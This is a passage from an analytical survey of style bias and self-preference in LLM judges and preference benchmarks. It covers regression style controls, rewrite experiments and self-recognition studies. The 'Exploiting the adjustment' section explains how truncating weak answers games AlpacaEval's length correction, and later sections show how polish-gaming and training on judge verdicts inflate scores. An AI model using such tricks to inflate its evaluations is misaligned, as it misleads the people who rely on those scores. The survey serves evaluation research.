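A stable coefficient can also describe the wrong relationship. Lists were associated with 13.8% higher odds of winning among the lowest-rated French models and 5.4% lower odds among the highest-rated, so a single coefficient misrepresents both groups. For length, the analyst can group the votes by the difference in length between the two answers and compare predicted with actual win rates in each group. If the regression predicts that much longer answers win 65% of the time but they win 58%, the effect levels off and a straight line overstates it. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* gives formulas for the relative length difference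 and the tanh curve. Fitting both would show which models' ranks depend on the choice between them.

### Exploiting the adjustment

The truncation trick on AlpacaEval cuts only a model's weak answers to a few characters, so the model loses when its answers are short and wins when the lengths match. When the length difference is set to zero, the regression then predicts a high win rate for every question, including those the model answered badly.

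AlpacaEval penalizes large length coefficients, so its regression attributes failures to the model's strength first and only the remainder to length. Even with this penalty, the doctored answers scored 12.2%, more than three times their raw win rate.

The trick would probably not have raised GPT-4's adjusted score, because the four versions in the published table already score 30.2% to 50.0% after adjustment with their answers intact. The trick still shows that the adjustment can give a ruined set of answers far too much credit.

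One of the simpler corrections is even easier to exploit. It averages the win rate on answers longer than the baseline's with the win rate on shorter ones. Suppose a developer leaves ten strong answers slightly longer than the baseline's and truncates the other 795. If the model wins all ten and loses the rest, its raw win rate is 1.2%, but the average of the two groups' win rates is 50%. In the test by Dubois and colleagues, truncation raised this average by 40.8 points and the score from the regression with its penalty by 8.5.

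Warning signs that a regression control is wrong include a cluster of very short answers, an unusually large length coefficient and a wide gap between the raw and adjusted scores. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both scores, which at least lets readers see the gap.

A shared coefficient resists truncation, but developers can still switch to features that the regression doesn't record. For example, Arena's first style control didn't count tables, so any votes a model won by adding tables would count towards its strength.

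### Testing a coefficient with rewrites

A randomised experiment can test a style coefficient directly. The analyst uses the coefficient to predict how a rewrite will change the win rate, then shows the rewritten answers to new voters and compares the result with the prediction.

Suppose the fitted length coefficient is 0.4, as in the first example, and a rewriter pads some answers, raising the length difference by 0.5 units. The log-odds of winning should then rise by 0.2. If paraphrases that keep the original length win 50% of their votes, the padded versions should win 55.0% against the same rivals. If the true effect of length is only 0.1, they will win about 51.2%. An experiment needs about 2,800 votes on each version for an 80% chance of telling these two results apart.

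The rewrite has to match the claim being tested. For example, a low result for padded answers wouldn't rule out a preference for longer answers that read well.

No published study seems to start from a fitted style coefficient and test it this way. Yang and colleagues came closest, in a follow-up to their comparisons of legal documents. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the documents at three intended levels of quality, and the document intended to be better was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons. The lawyers chose the better document about as often when the length difference was small (64.0%) as when it was large (65.7%), and a regression on the size of the difference found no significant effect (*p* = 0.206). From these results, an analyst could easily have concluded that length hardly mattered.

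The researchers then reversed the lengths by keeping each excellent document and having Claude write a longer version of the weaker one. If the excellent document had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,200, the new version had about 2,800. Twelve of the original lawyers returned to judge the new pairs.

| Comparison | Judgments | Chose the excellent document, original lengths | Chose the excellent document, lengths reversed |
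|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| Both | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The regression missed this because the original data had very few short but better documents. It could test only whether a bigger difference in length had a bigger effect, but the lawyers may have responded mainly to which document was longer.

If the reversal changed only the direction of the length effect, the size of that effect is half of the 26.7-point drop, or 13.3 points, which is about two-thirds of the excellent documents' original 20.3-point lead over an even split. But the long versions were new documents, not padded copies, and may have contained more useful analysis. The study had no control in which Claude rewrote the weaker document at its original length. With only 12 lawyers, the 95% interval for the drop runs from 11 to 41 points.

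AlpacaEval's test with concise and detailed instructions is only a partial check, because any gap left after the adjustment may reflect a real difference in quality. Rewrites that keep every claim would remove most of that doubt. Reber and colleagues compare naive estimates from observational data with double-rewrite estimates from an experiment, but the naive method doesn't adjust for anything, so its failure is little evidence against a careful regression.

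Li and colleagues said in 2024 that they looked forward to running randomised trials of length and Markdown on Chatbot Arena. In October 2026, Arena's copy of their post still described the trials as future work, and Arena doesn't appear to have published any results. The follow-up on tone added more features to the regression instead. Arena may have run a trial privately, but its published style coefficients still come from observational data.

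Markdown would be the easiest feature to start with, because a site could randomly show or hide an answer's formatting without a rewriter. Zilinskas and colleagues urged arenas to run such experiments in September 2026. They also suggest testing whether removing formatting changes more votes after one question than after several, as it should if formatting mainly helps voters find their way around an unfamiliar model's answer.

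## Separating self-recognition from quality when a model judges its own answers

Self-preference is a model judge's tendency to favour its own answers. It can distort results whenever one model both writes answers and scores them, as often happens in benchmarks and in training. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out that an ordinary win rate can't reveal the problem, since a strong model may favour its own answers simply because they are better.

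### Three explanations

Suppose a judge compares its own answer to the coat question with another model's and picks its own. Its answer may be better, for example because it gives £75 and the other gives £80. The judge may instead favour its answer because it recognises its own text, perhaps by the choice of words. It may also make the same mistake when judging as it made when answering. A model that treats an equal percentage rise and cut as cancelling out will answer £80, and as a judge it will pick £80 whichever model wrote it.

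Each explanation predicts different results.

| Explanation | The judge's own answer is wrong | Someone else rewords both answers | Another model gives the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer | No preference for it | No change | No preference for it |
| Self-recognition | Preference remains | Preference weakens | Weaker preference |
| Same mistake twice | Preference remains | No change | Equally strong preference |

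Self-recognition here means that a model can pick out its own text more often than chance. It doesn't require self-awareness, and a model could prefer its own text without recognising it.

### Training a model to recognise its own text

The recognition hypothesis comes from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. Each model then compared its summary with one by a person or another model, choosing the better summary in one prompt and the one it had written in another. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time. When two models judged each other's summaries against their own, their average preferences for their own work added up to more than 100%, so at least one of them overrated its own summaries.

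The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, using 500 articles. Recognition rose above 90%, and self-preference rose roughly in proportion. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same relationship between recognition and self-preference. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes self-preference. The training rewarded a model for choosing its own summary from a pair, and the model may have kept choosing it when asked which summary it preferred.

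Preference could also cause self-recognition, if a judge claims a text as its own because it likes it. Panickssery and colleagues checked whether training had improved the models' summaries, and found that judges slightly preferred the ones written before training. This rules out better writing as the reason for the increase, but a judge could still be using quality as a clue to authorship.

St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, found strong signs that models asked to identify their own text pick whichever text looks better. They tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code. When models saw two texts side by side, their success at recognising their own text closely tracked how often they rated it as better (*R*² between 0.61 and 0.89, depending on the type of text). Models also did well at recognition against weaker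 rivals and worse than chance against stronger ones, as expected if they were choosing by apparent quality.

Quality doesn't seem to fully explain self-recognition. For 21 of 23 model configurations, the fitted recognition rate was above chance even against a rival with the same Arena rating. But equal ratings from human voters don't mean that the judge considers the two texts equally good. A judge that prefers its own style and claims to have written whichever text it prefers would also beat chance.

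St. Amand and colleagues also trained a small OpenAI model, GPT-OSS 20B, to claim text by Qwen 3.0 30B as its own. After this training, it ranked Qwen's AlpacaEval answers 1.14 positions higher than before. A similar experiment with Qwen as the judge produced a shift of 0.33. Training a judge on authorship can therefore change which answers it prefers, but the judge may have learned to choose a certain kind of text whatever the question.

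### Tasks with checkable answers

Summaries have no answer key, so it is hard to tell when a model is right to prefer its own. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, instead used maths problems (MATH500), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and programming tasks (MBPP+). Eleven judges compared their answers with those of seven other models, in both orders. The analysis of right and wrong preferences uses only pairs with exactly one correct answer, and has two main measures:

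$$\text{Legitimate share} = \frac{\text{judge picks its own answer, which is right}}{\text{judge picks its own answer}}$$

$$\text{Harmful rate} = \frac{\text{judge picks its own answer, which is wrong}}{\text{judge's own answer is wrong}}$$

A judge can have a high legitimate share and a high harmful rate at once. Suppose it is right in 90 of 100 pairs and picks its own answer in 88 of those. It also picks its own answer in 8 of the 10 pairs where it is wrong. The legitimate share, meaning the fraction of its self-picks that are correct, is 88/96, or 92%, and the harmful rate, meaning the fraction of its errors that favor its own answer, is 8/10, or 80%.

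In the published results, stronger models were generally better judges and made fewer mistakes, but they were more likely to prefer their own answer when it was wrong. Qwen2.5-72B was the strongest judge. On MATH500, about 97% of its self-preference was legitimate, but its harmful rate was 86%. On MMLU, its harmful rate was 73%.

These figures show that better quality can't fully explain why the judge picks its own answers. They don't show that the judge recognises those answers as its own, because a model that has just failed a hard problem is also likely to misjudge other solutions to it. A judge that guessed between two answers would have a harmful rate of 50% even without any self-preference.

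### Changing two words

If recognition depends on wording, changing the wording should reduce self-preference. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested this with multiple-choice questions about long passages. Each answer gave an option and a short explanation, so the experimenters could tell which of two answers was right. They focused on harmful cases, where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right.

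Another model, Llama-3.3-70B, replaced two words in the judge's explanation with synonyms. Among the five main judges, recognition fell and accuracy on harmful cases rose. The table shows the results for four additional judges.

| Judge | Accuracy on harmful cases | After changing two words | Recognition | After changing two words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
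| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

The gains are modest, and three of these judges still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. The gains are also only loosely related to self-recognition. Mistral's accuracy improved most, although it hardly ever recognised its own answers to begin with.

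The synonyms might have made the explanations worse, which would also make judges less likely to choose them. To test this, Mahbub and Feng showed the same edited answers to judges that hadn't written them, and those judges' preferences changed much less. Thirty human raters also found no difference in quality across 500 examples. A drop in quality is therefore unlikely to explain most of the effect.

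A judge that comes to favor its own answers less may also reject good ones. Across all pairs with one right answer, accuracy rose for six of nine judges, but DeepSeek-V3's fell by 2.8 points.

A similar test on code is harder to reconcile with the recognition hypothesis. Another model restyled the judge's program, and the experimenters kept only versions that produced the same output in every test. When Llama-3.3-70B compared its own faulty programs with correct ones by GPT-3.5, restyling raised its accuracy from 23% to 55%, but its recognition rate stayed at about 14%. These percentages imply only about 22 programs, so the improvement may be partly due to chance. Even so, something other than recognition, at least as measured here, seems to have changed the verdicts.

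### Why fuller paraphrase had the opposite effect

Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the difference in style entirely by having the judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers would sound like the judge. But self-recognition and harmful self-preference increased.

They conclude that once the style matches, the judge picks the answer whose content it agrees with. This fits the third explanation, in which the judge makes the same mistake twice. Rewriting also changes what the recognition question measures. The judge has now worded both answers, so when asked which is its own, it may just pick the one it believes is correct.

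Agreement on content is a plausible cause, but the experiment doesn't isolate it because only the rival's answer was fully paraphrased. If the judge dropped a piece of evidence while paraphrasing the rival's explanation, that answer would lose more often because it had become worse. The reported human check covers the synonym replacements, not these longer rewrites.

Mahbub and Feng also set style against content by having the judge and its rival each write an explanation for the other's option. The three stronger judges chose the rival's correct option more often when they had written its explanation themselves. The two weaker judges tended to favour the rival's explanation and stay with their own wrong option. Mahbub and Feng see the first result as a sign of self-recognition. But stronger models probably also write better explanations, which could produce both results without self-recognition.

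### Who should paraphrase, and why both answers

A model that wrote neither answer and won't judge them should paraphrase both, using the same instruction. The effect of rewriting then applies equally to both answers, as with any paraphrase-only control. The invented figures below show what can go wrong otherwise. In this example, recognition adds 8 points to the judge's preference for its own wrong answer. Paraphrasing removes this advantage but also makes any answer 7 points less likely to win.

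| Answers paraphrased | Judge picks its own wrong answer | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60% | – |
| Judge's only | 45% | −15 points |
| Rival's only | 67% | +7 points |
| Both | 52% | −8 points |

Only the last row gives the correct effect of recognition. Paraphrasing only the judge's answer nearly doubles the estimate, while paraphrasing only the rival's makes self-preference appear to grow. The second and third rows resemble Mahbub and Feng's two main results, so changing only one answer could explain those results too. Their control with other judges makes this unlikely for the synonyms, but the fuller paraphrase had no such control. They say they haven't tested changes to both answers.

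The paraphraser should also come from a different model family than the judge. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* that, on coding tasks, most judges gave too much credit to related models as well as to themselves. Llama-3.3-70B, which chose the synonyms, is related to three of Mahbub and Feng's five main judges. This probably matters little when the paraphraser replaces only two words, but it could matter if it rewrites a whole answer.

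Even a perfect paraphrase of both answers preserves the judge's mistaken belief, because a paraphrase must keep the claims the same. Measuring the effect of that belief requires a different comparison.

### Comparing equally wrong answers

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replace the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If *s* is the probability that the judge picks the first of two answers, the self-preference on one question is:

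$$\Delta s = s(\text{judge's wrong answer, right answer}) - s(\text{other model's wrong answer, right answer})$$

Suppose a judge picks its own wrong answer 50% of the time and another model's wrong answer 48% of the time. Only 2 percentage points of its harmful rate come from authorship, and the rest comes from poor judgment on hard questions.

The researchers repeated four earlier studies with this baseline, including the three described above. On average, the baseline accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. On MATH500, it reduced measured self-preference by an average of 98.8%, and only two of eleven judges still had a statistically significant preference for their own answers, compared with seven of the eleven on MMLU.

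That contrast is smaller than it sounds. The average excess over the baseline, calculated from the published table, is 2.0 points on MATH500 and 6.9 points on MMLU. The 98.8% reduction averages very different results. Some judges preferred the other model's wrong answer, which counts as a reduction of more than 100%.

| Judge | Task | Probability of picking its own wrong answer | Excess over another model's wrong answer | Wrong answers | *p* |
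|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.7% | 9.4 points | 29 | 0.051 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 52.8% | 10.3 points | 111 | 0.0005 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH500 | 54.1% | 20.0 points | 20 | 0.0004 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0% | 19.3 points | 50 | < 0.0001 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH500 | 21.4% | −3.8 points | 50 | 0.820 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 points | 58 | < 0.0001 |

The two Qwen models have about the same excess on both tasks. The smaller model's MATH500 result falls just short of significance because there are so few wrong answers. Llama-3.3-70B's excess, by contrast, differs between tasks. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that the effect on MMLU may come from a preference, acquired in training, for certain styles of persuasion.

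Even with this baseline, a judge could favour its own wrong answer because it repeats the same mistake when judging. If it evaluates B as correct and the other model chose C, it will favour its own answer of B. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only other models that had made the same wrong choice as the judge. The results were consistent with the main ones, though less precise. This suggests that agreement on the final answer is probably not the whole explanation, but the judge may still agree with more of its own reasoning than of another model's.

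Some of the matched answers may also differ in quality. In the repeat of the original news-summary study, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less than other inferior summaries. Such a large reversal could mean that the original self-preference was an artefact, or that the replacement summaries were better than the judges' own. GPT-5 had judged only that each was worse than a reference summary, not that the two were equally bad.

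### Marking one criterion at a time

Judges increasingly mark answers against a list of yes-or-no criteria, called a rubric. Pombal and colleagues tested twelve judges on rubrics whose criteria a program could check, such as whether code passes a given test. For each judge, they calculated how often it marked a failed criterion as met in its own answers, then divided this by the same rate for unrelated models' answers. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

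On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, GPT-5's ratio was 20 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.8. On IFEval, which tests simple instructions such as avoiding commas, the ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47 and most were statistically compatible with 1. Self-preference on IFEval was weaker when judges used rubrics than when they chose between two answers. This fits St. Amand and colleagues' finding that models recognise their own text more easily when they see it beside another text.

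A strong model's failures may simply be harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues therefore grouped the programs by how accurately all twelve judges had marked them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups. GPT-OSS 120B's ratio fell from 6.0 overall to 1.1 in the hardest group, so difficulty may explain much of that model's apparent bias, although Pombal and colleagues describe its ratio as staying high.

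They also asked nine of the judges whether they had written each answer. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for answers the judges said they had written and 0.72 for the rest. The recognition hypothesis would explain this difference, but so would a tendency to claim authorship of any program that seems correct, since the judge would also give that program credit.

Familiarity could also cause self-preference, since a judge may like text it finds predictable. But self-preference on LiveCodeBench remained (1.48) even when Pombal and colleagues compared only the most predictable quarter of the programs.

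Shared mistakes clearly play some part. When every model had failed a criterion, judges from five different families agreed more than expected by chance on which of those failures to mark as passes. A majority vote therefore can't remove all the errors. On GPT-5's programs, a panel of these five judges reduced the ratio from 20 to 4.2.

### Telling the judge who wrote the answer

Experimenters can also change the apparent author without changing the text. Panickssery and colleagues did this by swapping the author labels on pairs of summaries. The judgments of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 followed the labels on one set of news articles, but the labels had no clear effect on the other set or on Llama 2.

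Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, ran a larger test on material that contained none of the models' own wording. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences, and did this 30 times. The models then rated all 300 selections on a seven-point scale. The choices alone partly identified the model that made them, since a simple classifier could name the right model about half the time, compared with 10% by chance.

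Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average ratings. Kimi K2.6 favoured its own by 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after adjusting for selection quality and judge strictness and excluding two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. With those two included, it was 0.18 points, though the effect was not significant in a statistical model that let self-preference vary between judges.

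Labeling a selection "your own selection" instead of "another language model's" raised its score by 0.43 points on average, and the true author made no difference. Six judges raised scores for work labeled as their own and lowered scores for work labeled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 did only the first, and GPT-5.5 did only the second.

Chae and colleagues found a smaller effect on research proposals. They first had Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrite all 90 proposals in a common style. Haiku wasn't a judge, but one of the judges was another Claude model. Labeling a proposal as the judge's own then raised its overall score by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale but lowered its feasibility score by about 0.1.

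These experiments show that information about authorship can change a judge's verdict, but not that judges work out authorship when nobody tells them. A developer should still remove author labels, including phrases such as "your previous answer", before asking a model to judge.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from different measures. The table shows how two invented judges would look under each.

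| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Approves its own wrong answers | 60% | 2% |
| Approves other models' equally wrong answers | 54% | 0.1% |
| Harmful rate (Chen and colleagues) | 60% | 2% |
| Excess over the baseline (Roytburg and colleagues) | 6 points | 1.9 points |
| Ratio (Pombal and colleagues) | 1.1 | 20 |

Judge A has the worst harmful rate, and Judge B has the worst ratio. GPT-5's ratio of 20 probably resembles Judge B's, because GPT-5 marked 97% of the LiveCodeBench criteria correctly. Anyone deciding whether to use a judge needs the two underlying rates as well as the summary.

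The choice of measure may also explain why studies disagree about whether reasoning reduces self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that harmful self-preference fell when judges reasoned at length before giving a verdict. Roytburg and colleagues found mixed results, with increases for Qwen models, and Pombal and colleagues found no reduction. Suppose reasoning lowers a judge's approval of its own wrong answers from 40% to 20%, and of other models' wrong answers from 40% to 10%. The harmful rate halves, but the excess rises from 0 to 10 points and the ratio from 1 to 2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a similar pattern on IFEval. With low reasoning effort instead of the default, its accuracy rose from 84% to 92% and its ratio from 0.98 to 1.56, though the intervals for the two ratios overlap.

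Differences in measures don't explain the disagreement about content as easily. Mahbub and Feng suggest that judges favour answers they agree with, yet Chae and colleagues' judges showed no clear preference for story elements they had chosen themselves. The difference between the tasks may explain this, because a judge's belief about which answer is correct could be much firmer than its preference among story elements. A better test would use questions with right answers, have an unrelated model paraphrase every answer, and compare the judge's wrong answer with another model's answer that makes the same mistake. None of these studies combines all three steps.

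## Deciding whether a style effect is an error

A rewriting experiment can show that a judge prefers the bulleted version of an answer, but not that the judge is wrong to prefer it. Calling the preference an error requires a standard for how the judge should have responded, and researchers disagree about what it should be.

### The case for treating style as a nuisance

The coat has only one correct price, and bold type doesn't change it. An evaluator judging correctness should therefore give the same verdict on plain and polished versions of an answer. Style is also easy to change. Anyone can add headings to a wrong answer in seconds, so if an evaluator rewards headings, many of the answers it receives will soon have them.

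Most definitions of judge bias take this view. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* defines length bias as favouring longer answers "despite comparable or lower task-related quality". *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) defines bias as any influence from factors unrelated to an answer's true quality. Its example is a judge at a network operations centre that prefers a long, vague troubleshooting guide to the one command that would fix the fault.

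The formal version is an invariance test. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) explains that the analyst changes a property they believe does not causally affect the correct verdict, then checks whether the evaluator's verdict stays the same.

Whether a style effect is an error depends on what the analyst believes is irrelevant to quality. If a technician can follow a guide written as numbered steps but gets lost when it is written as a dense paragraph, the numbering is part of the guide's quality. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that the correct label often depends partly on features that researchers call spurious. In those cases, the experiment shouldn't require the evaluator's verdict to stay the same when the feature changes.

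### Two legitimate roles for style

Style can be part of what the user wants. Someone cooking from a recipe is better off with numbered steps than with a paragraph containing the same facts. But people also want things that don't help them. For example, participants in the citation experiment trusted answers more when they had random links.

Style can also be a clue to something hard to check. A person with ten minutes to assess a 40-page legal memo may reasonably take its careful organisation as a sign of careful research.

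A rewrite affects these two roles differently. Numbering the recipe's steps makes the recipe better, so a judge that raises its score is right. Reorganising the memo doesn't change the quality of the legal research, so a judge that now rates the research more highly is wrong about this memo, even if relying on organisation works well for ordinary memos. Controlled rewriting breaks the link between a clue and what it indicates, so any reliance on the clue will look like an error.

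*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) similarly separates prediction from causation. If reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, the word "pizza" predicts a positive review, but replacing it with "sushi" doesn't make the review negative. Conversely, if negation is equally common in positive and negative reviews, the word "isn't" doesn't predict whether a review is positive, yet inserting it can reverse the review's meaning. Eisenstein concludes that spurious correlations can't be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the task.

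### When a clue helps and when it misleads

In *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, Rolf Reber (not the Reber of RATE) and Unkelbach (2010) argue that the ease of reading a statement is one such clue. Repetition makes a statement easier to process, so if most of the statements a person has encountered are true, those that feel easy are more likely to be true.

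But ease of reading can have other causes. *Processing of veracity cues* describes an experiment in which people read statements in black or yellow type on a white background. They judged the black statements true more often than chance, whether or not the statements were true.

Bayes' rule shows how much a clue is worth. Suppose 60% of answers are right, and that 70% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones are polished. The odds that a polished answer is right are:

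$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{polished})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{polished})} = \frac{0.6}{0.4}\times\frac{0.7}{0.3} = 3.5$$

Odds of 3.5 to 1 correspond to a probability of 78%. If writers learn that polished answers win, those with weak answers have the most to gain from polish, so they will adopt it more eagerly.

| | Ordinary answers | After writers optimise for polish |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that are polished | 70% | 80% |
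| Wrong answers that are polished | 30% | 95% |
| Chance that a polished answer is right | 78% | 56% |
| Chance that a plain answer is right | 39% | 86% |
| Accuracy of accepting only polished answers | 70% | 50% |

On ordinary answers, accepting only the polished ones is right more often than accepting everything, which would be right 60% of the time. Once writers adapt to this rule, it is right less often than accepting everything. Training a model on an evaluator's verdicts can unintentionally produce the same change, because training reinforces whatever the evaluator favors.

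The value of a clue also depends on how well the evaluator can check the answer directly. Suppose the evaluator of the ordinary answers has a check that is right 95% of the time, with errors unrelated to polish. A plain answer that passes is still 92% likely to be right, and a polished answer that fails is only 16% likely to be right, so polish should never change the verdict. If the check is right only 60% of the time, the plain answer that passes is 49% likely to be right and the polished answer that fails is 70% likely to be right. The evaluator then does best to accept every polished answer and reject every plain one, whatever the check shows. Relying on style is therefore reasonable for the memo if nobody has time to check it, but hard to defend for the coat question.

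### A clue that reversed in scientific papers

Scientific writing may have gone through a similar change. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tested whether the complexity of a preprint (a paper posted before peer review), measured by sentence length and syllables per word, was related to its later publication. Preprints with more complex writing were more likely to be published if they showed no sign of LLM assistance, but less likely if they did. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference followed the same pattern.

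The study is correlational, detects LLM use from abstracts alone, and ends in June 2024. Publication also depends on reviewers, who may dislike prose that sounds machine-written. Their dislike could produce the reversal even if complex writing still indicated good research.

An evaluator that expects gaming shouldn't necessarily ignore a clue altogether. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, model the problem as:

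$$x = \eta + m\beta\gamma$$

For writing, *x* is the polish the evaluator sees, and η is the polish the writer would have used anyway, which the evaluator wants to know. β is the weight the evaluator gives to polish, γ is the writer's ability to game the evaluation, and *m* is how easy polish is to fake.

In the illustration, a naive evaluator starts with a weight of 1, which is correct when nobody is gaming. Writers respond by gaming, and the evaluator re-estimates the weight until it settles at 0.7. Committing to a lower weight, such as 0.6, makes the verdicts more accurate. The data would then support a weight of about 0.75, but raising the weight to match would bring back the gaming. The model assumes that gaming produces nothing of value, so it fits empty flourishes better than headings that help readers.

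### Judges that follow the more informative answer

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a clue misleads more often. The judges, models that can process images, compared two answers to a question about a picture. GPT-4o, without access to the picture, marked which answer was more informative, meaning it went further beyond a minimal reply. In one benchmark, people had preferred the less informative answer in 32% of cases.

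With that mix, the judges agreed with people more than 65% of the time. When the researchers removed cases until informativeness was misleading in half of those left, agreement fell to around 55%, slightly above chance.

The judges were the same on both benchmarks. GPT-4o agreed with people in 85.3% of cases where they preferred the more informative answer and 26.3% where they preferred the less informative one. Weighting these figures by the mix of cases gives 66% agreement on the original benchmark and 56% on the balanced one. If people preferred the less informative answer in more than about 60% of cases, GPT-4o would do worse than chance. The relevant mix is the one a judge will encounter in use, although Zou and colleagues say the balanced mix better reflects the judges' real performance.

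Informativeness isn't purely stylistic, since a more informative answer usually makes more claims. It is a clue here because a judge can assess it without looking at the picture. Length explains only part of the effect. After the researchers padded the shorter answers to match the longer ones, the gap between GPT-4o's two agreement rates fell from 59 points to 45.

These judges' reliance on the clue is hard to justify, because they could often have checked the answers. When asked the question directly, they often answered it correctly, but then chose an answer that contradicted their own. Removing the picture lowered GPT-4o's agreement with people by only one point.

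The most effective remedy was to have the judge correct both answers against the picture, merge them, and compare each original with the result. GPT-4o's agreement with people rose from 26.3% to 45.3% where informativeness was misleading, and from 85.3% to 90.1% where it wasn't. Using the judge's own answer as the reference helped in the misleading cases but hurt in the others, because the judge rejected correct details that its own answer omitted.

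### Whether judges' preferences track measured ability

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, asked whether the models that LLM judges prefer also do better on tests with known answers. They combined 19 existing benchmarks into SOS-Bench, which has 152,380 items covering world knowledge, instruction following and safety. The table shows three models before and after training on preference pairs. The last column gives the win rate on Arena-Hard-Auto, where an LLM judge compares each answer with a baseline model's.

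| Data for initial training | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

The judge's scores rose a lot, while world knowledge fell by 1.0 to 1.8 points. Changes in instruction following were within the margin of error. Safety improved in all three models, so the paper's claim that judges' preferences don't correlate with any of these abilities seems too strong.

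Feuer and colleagues also compared rankings of eight leading models. Arena-Hard-Auto's rankings had a correlation of 0.81 with human votes on Chatbot Arena, and of 0.51 and 0.40 with two conventional test suites. The judge may therefore predict votes better than it predicts ability, but eight models are too few to establish this. The 95% interval for the 0.51 correlation runs from about −0.30 to 0.89.

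To see what drives the judge's preferences, the researchers had it score style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness as well as overall quality. Across models, the style score correlated with the overall score at 0.999, compared with 0.88 for correctness. Style may not have determined the verdict, though, because the judge gave all the scores together and could have formed an overall opinion first, then marked style to match.

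Editing the answers provides better evidence. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered a model's score by 13%, while compressing the answers lowered it by 63% and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%. The edits aren't equally large, since sarcasm affects the whole answer, and the compressed versions may have lost content. Still, 13% is a small penalty for an important false claim in an answer that someone will act on.

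### Four standards for an error

The strictest standard is zero effect, which counts any change in a judge's evaluation after a content-preserving rewrite as an error. It needs no human ratings, but it penalises a judge for favouring a layout that helps readers.

A second standard is whether the judge responds as people do. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which evaluates spoken conversations, LLM judges favoured longer responses by 17.3%, and people favoured them by 12.9%. All of the 17.3% is bias under the zero-effect standard, but only the 4.4-point difference is bias under the human standard. Matching people makes sense if the judge replaces their votes, but a judge that matches them also reproduces their mistakes. The crowd in Wu and Aji's experiment rated long answers with major errors above short correct ones.

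Using expert judgments as the standard avoids some of those mistakes. But style can sway experts too, as the lawyers' response to length suggests, and experts may not need the explanations or layout that help a beginner.

The remaining standard is whether users do better. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, people estimated how likely a model's answer was to be right. Matching the wording of the model's explanations to its confidence made these estimates more accurate and helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. A judge that ignored tone would miss this benefit. User outcomes are closest to what most developers care about, but measuring them is slow and expensive.

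### How the verdict on lists changes

The first two rows of the table use results from Bharadwaj and colleagues, whose reward models chose the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs. The last two rows are invented.

| Standard | Evidence | Verdict on the reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Zero effect | An indifferent model would choose the list in 50% of pairs | Large error |
| Human preference | People chose the list about as often, and disagreed with the models on 13–15% of pairs | Little overall error |
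| Expert preference | Experts choose the list for 90% of procedures but 30% of explanations | Error on explanations |
| User outcomes | Lists halve mistakes in following procedures and make no difference to understanding explanations | Correct on procedures, and harmful on explanations only if it makes a worse answer win |

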